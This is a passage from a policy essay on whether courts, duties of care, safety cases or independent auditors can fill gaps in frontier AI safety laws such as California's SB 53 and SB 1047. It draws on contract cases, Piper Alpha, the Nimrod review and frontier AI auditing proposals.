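None of these documents contains a pass mark for a frontier model's safeguards. The ISO/IEC 42001 drafters know how to write one, since ISO has published fire ratings and load limits for decades. But they lack an agreed measurement to base it on, and even if they had one, rival companies and national delegations would have to agree on the number. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, but a developer could adopt every standard described here and still be free to decide, after seeing the results, how many successful attacks are too many.

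## Can general duties, courts or auditors fill the gaps instead?

Nobody can write down every requirement, and trying to do so produces a long text that soon goes out of date. Legal systems have other ways to handle what drafters leave out. A court can read a missing term into a text, and a legislature can impose a general duty to be careful. A regulator can refuse permission until a company shows that its system is safe, or an auditor can check the company's work.

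### Terms that go without saying

English courts sometimes enforce a contract term that nobody wrote. Under the test Lord Justice MacKinnon described in *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939), a court treats a term as part of the contract if it is so obvious that it goes without saying. He imagined an officious bystander suggesting the term while the two parties were making their bargain, and both testily replying "Oh, of course!" A tenant whose landlord fitted smoke alarms without batteries would have a good chance under this test.

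Courts add unstated terms to contracts sparingly. The leading modern case is the UK Supreme Court's *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company (Jersey)* (2015). The retailer had paid a quarter's rent in advance, then used a clause that let it end its lease about a month into the quarter. It wanted the rest of the rent back, but the lease did not mention a refund. The law firm Lewis Silkin's commentary, *What’s obvious to some is not obvious to all*, suggests that some landlords had been giving such refunds because it was obviously the right thing to do. The trial judge sided with the retailer, but the Supreme Court did not.

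Lord Neuberger explained in *Marks and Spencer* that a judge should ask what reasonable people in the parties' position would have agreed at the time, whatever the actual parties privately intended. A judge can add a term only if it is obvious or if the contract would lack "commercial or practical coherence" without it. It is not enough that the term is fair or that the parties would have accepted it if asked. In *Trollope and Colls* (1973), an earlier dispute over a building contract, the House of Lords refused to add a term because at least four versions of it were possible. Simmons & Simmons' *English contract law case profile* (2016) concluded that parties now have to provide for every practical possibility themselves.

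The bystander's question also helps sort the gaps in AI rules by cause. If he had asked a company's drafters whether anyone would check that the safeguards worked, they would have said "of course". If he had proposed a yearly audit to New York's negotiators, they would have disagreed about it. If he had asked how often a filter may fail, nobody would have had an answer. A court could therefore supply only the first of these terms, and only in general terms. It might hold that somebody must test the filter, but it could not choose between a 200-hour test and a 700-hour one.

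### Could a court do this for a safety framework?

A voluntary framework is usually not a contract, because the company publishes it without getting a promise in return. A large customer could change that by writing the framework into its purchase agreement. The customer could then sue if the company broke a promise in the framework, and could ask the court to imply a promise that was too obvious to write down.

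SB 53 instead gives a framework legal force through a statute. Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1858*, California's general rule for how judges read statutes and legal instruments, requires them "not to insert what has been omitted" but lets them declare what a text contains "in terms or in substance". A judge could hold that a promise of safeguards is in substance a promise of safeguards that work.

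The next section of the code, Counsel Stack's *California § 1859*, directs courts to follow the legislature's intention when reading a statute and the parties' intention when reading an instrument. Neither rule helps much here. The legislature replaced "in specific detail" with "approaches", so it seems to have intended to ask for less. A framework has only one party, so if a court treated it as an instrument, OpenAI's account of what it had meant by its clause on internal use would count in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI would fare worse under the English test, because several informed readers saw no exception in that clause, so the exception can hardly have been obvious.

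SB 53 also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but in the Act's framework section, Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), the exemption applies only to the ban on false or misleading statements. If a company skips a test that its framework requires because it sincerely believes the test did not apply, its public claim to have complied might be exempt, but skipping the test could still be a violation.

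The word "reasonable" gives a court one way to consider what specialists take for granted. A company that announced strong safeguards without ever testing them would struggle to defend the announcement as reasonable, even if it made the announcement sincerely.

### Deciding before or after

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished laws by when somebody works out what they require. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. They leave a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, for a court to interpret afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time a driver has to guess what it means or a judge has to apply it. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and similar from case to case, while standards suit rare or varied conduct.

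A calculation with invented numbers shows how this might work for AI. Suppose a precise rule on testing safeguards costs $5 million more to write than a general standard, and saves $50,000 in legal advice and argument each time a company decides whether to release a model. The rule pays for itself after

$5,000,000 ÷ $50,000 = 100 decisions

If the companies make 40 such decisions a year, a rule takes two and a half years to pay for itself. A rule that new methods of attack make useless after one year never does. The calculation leaves out the damage from a bad release, which could be far larger than any legal bill.

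AI's rapid change and small number of developers both favour standards over rules. But a standard normally becomes clearer as courts decide cases, and Kaplow noted that a first ruling can work much like a rule for everyone who comes later. Under SB 53 only the attorney general can seek penalties, and the companies have good reasons to settle. Years could pass before a court explained what an "adequate" safeguard is, and by then the model in the case would be obsolete. Until then, the companies' own lawyers would in practice decide what the standard requires.

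### The duty of care in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed that year, shows how a standard for AI might be written. Its final text would have required developers to "take reasonable care" to implement appropriate safeguards against critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Reasonable care is the ordinary test in negligence law and, as Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* pointed out, does not oblige anyone to prevent every harm.

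American lawyers often explain the test with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the probability of harm, and L is the size of the harm. A 700-hour test of a filter would cost about $140,000, so against a harm of $500 million it is worth doing if it cuts the probability by more than about one in 3,600. A company could not defend an untested filter merely by pointing out that its own policy never mentioned tests. In practice nobody can estimate P that finely, and the two sides' experts would argue about it.

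The bill listed four things for a court to consider: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison could help a developer escape liability for omitting a precaution that the whole industry neglects. But the bill made none of the four conclusive, and negligence law does not always excuse a common omission. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for not carrying working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm, although few tug owners supplied them.

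SB 1047 did not rely on the general duty alone. Several narrower provisions dealt directly with assumptions that SB 53 leaves unstated:

- The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them.
- The developer had to assess a model before using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, so testing came before most internal use.
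- It had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.
- Every year a senior officer had to sign a statement that included the risk that following the protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm.

With the last of these, the drafters asked companies to report on the danger of literal compliance in their own documents.

An earlier version of the bill went further and would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The committee thought the bill's risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. If so, much of the bill put into law what specialists took for granted, and opponents were objecting to who could enforce it.

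The final bill's largest civil penalties applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, which might have been more useful, since a fine after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. A duty of care can fill gaps only if officials are willing to sue over near misses and judges have expert evidence about what a careful developer would have done.

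SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability" on developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* observes. People injured by a model can still try an ordinary negligence claim. But they would have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

### Making the operator prove it

On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve connected to a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. The platform had a permit system meant to prevent that, but the staff did not follow it properly.

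British offshore law consisted largely of detailed requirements for equipment and procedures when Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990. Cullen recommended replacing much of it with goals. Each operator would have to submit a safety case showing that it had found and controlled the major hazards on its own platform. Regulations followed in 1992, and an operator needs the Health and Safety Executive to accept its safety case before it can run a platform.

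A regulator can reject an operator's safety case if it leaves out a step, whereas a company that leaves a promise out of a framework gains freedom, because nobody can enforce a promise it did not make. If a developer had to make a safety case for a filter, it could not stop at "we have installed a filter", because the regulator would then ask how the developer knows that the filter works. The regulator could ask this without anyone having thought of the question years earlier and put it in a statute.

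A safety case helps only if somebody actually asks whether the system is safe. On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared its safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people involved treated this work as a paper exercise because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after 30 years of flying. BAE had left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified". The review also criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser, for approving the work without checking it properly.

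A safety case can leave an assumption unstated even though it should expose it. Haddon-Cave suggested calling it a "risk case" instead, so that writers would look for dangers rather than confirm that there were none.

### Safety cases for AI

OpenAI now favours structured safety documentation for training, and other developers refer to safety cases in their frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. Engineers develop a safety case from the first design until they retire the system, whereas many AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and its developer wants to release it.

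They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of careful decisions throughout their design, not because the planes "do not crash" in tests. On this view, an AI safety case should cover choices such as whether to remove dangerous biology from the training data, and how the company's culture affects its staff's decisions. The comparison is limited because an engineer can calculate the load on a turbine blade before anyone builds it, while an AI developer often learns what a model can do only by testing it. A safety case for AI will therefore have to rely more on tests than one for engines, even if the developer documents every earlier choice.

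Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template in which evidence supports the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument in between. A model's failure in a hacking test supports that claim only if the testers brought out its full ability, used the version that customers will get, and chose tasks that resemble real attacks. Leaving out the argument leaves these assumptions unstated, whereas a writer who had to set them out would have to defend each one.

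Some AI researchers distrust safety cases altogether. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and his co-authors, who called for test results with and without safeguards, worried that a developer could stop testing once it had one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout a system's life, and that safety engineers themselves warn against "paper safety". This answers the objection to the method but is less reassuring about how companies would use it, because the Ministry of Defence had decades of experience with dangerous machines and still accepted a flawed safety case for the Nimrod aircraft.

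Offshore operators answer to a regulator that can refuse them permission to operate and has engineers who understand platforms. An AI regulator would need the same power and equivalent expertise in AI. California's SB 53 gives no official the job of accepting or rejecting a company's framework, so a company there would also approve its own safety case.

### What an auditor can check

From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly "independent audit of compliance" with the framework section of its law (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" and explains any deviations, according to Levi and colleagues. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the auditor's access to unredacted documents and protections for the auditor's independence, including a ban on tying payment to the result.

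Critics object that such an auditor can only check a company against the text the company wrote. This is mostly right in Illinois, where the auditor can also check that the framework addresses all ten topics, but not that it addresses them well. The objection does not apply to every kind of audit. If a developer promises "appropriate safeguards", installs a filter and never tests it, the finding depends on what the auditor compares the company with.

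| Audit | What the auditor compares the company with | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The company's framework and the list of ten topics | Substantial compliance, perhaps with a recommendation to test |
| SB 1047 | A duty of reasonable care and a duty to write a protocol that outsiders can check | Violation of both duties |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The company's claims and policies, regulations, and industry best practice | No evidence that the filter works, and practice below the industry's best |

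The proposal in the last row comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls for auditors to choose their own measures instead of "simply validating companies' preselected approaches", and to examine whole companies, including their internal use of models. It defines four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, for all frontier AI, and calls for the leading companies to reach the second soon. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

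Brundage and colleagues expect an audit's conclusions to go out of date within days or weeks, so auditors would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and it would lapse when one of them stopped being true. An auditor might write, for example, that a finding holds only while the filter keeps its current settings. Such conditions would put in writing an assumption that frameworks often omit, that the tested system is the one people use. Without them, a yearly audit could describe a version of the product that is no longer in use.

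An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even with a fixed fee. The proposal therefore includes waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, rules against shopping for a lenient auditor, research into other ways of paying auditors, and a body that audits the auditors. Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI systems and could gain from such a market, though those organisations also have the expertise. Comparing companies with best practice can also miss problems that are common across the industry. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero on looking for unknown risks, so an auditor who compared a company with its peers might find nothing wrong if it never looked for them.

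*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report by Scott Singer and his co-authors, uses its title to describe California's approach. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, and government bodies verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well the precautions work. The report defends this as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for fixed rules. It lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make, and it recommends that the state strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation.

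The part of this arrangement that trusts developers is already in force, but the means of verifying what they do are weak. The framework section of SB 53 gives no official a right to inspect a model or read its test logs. It requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their documents for five years, but not to show them to anyone. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access to the full protocol and the full audit report on request.

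Verification also needs people who can recognise a bad answer, and few people can. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI. The state gains an official who knows the field, but he learned it alongside people whose claims he may have to check, so he is likely to find the same things obvious as they do.
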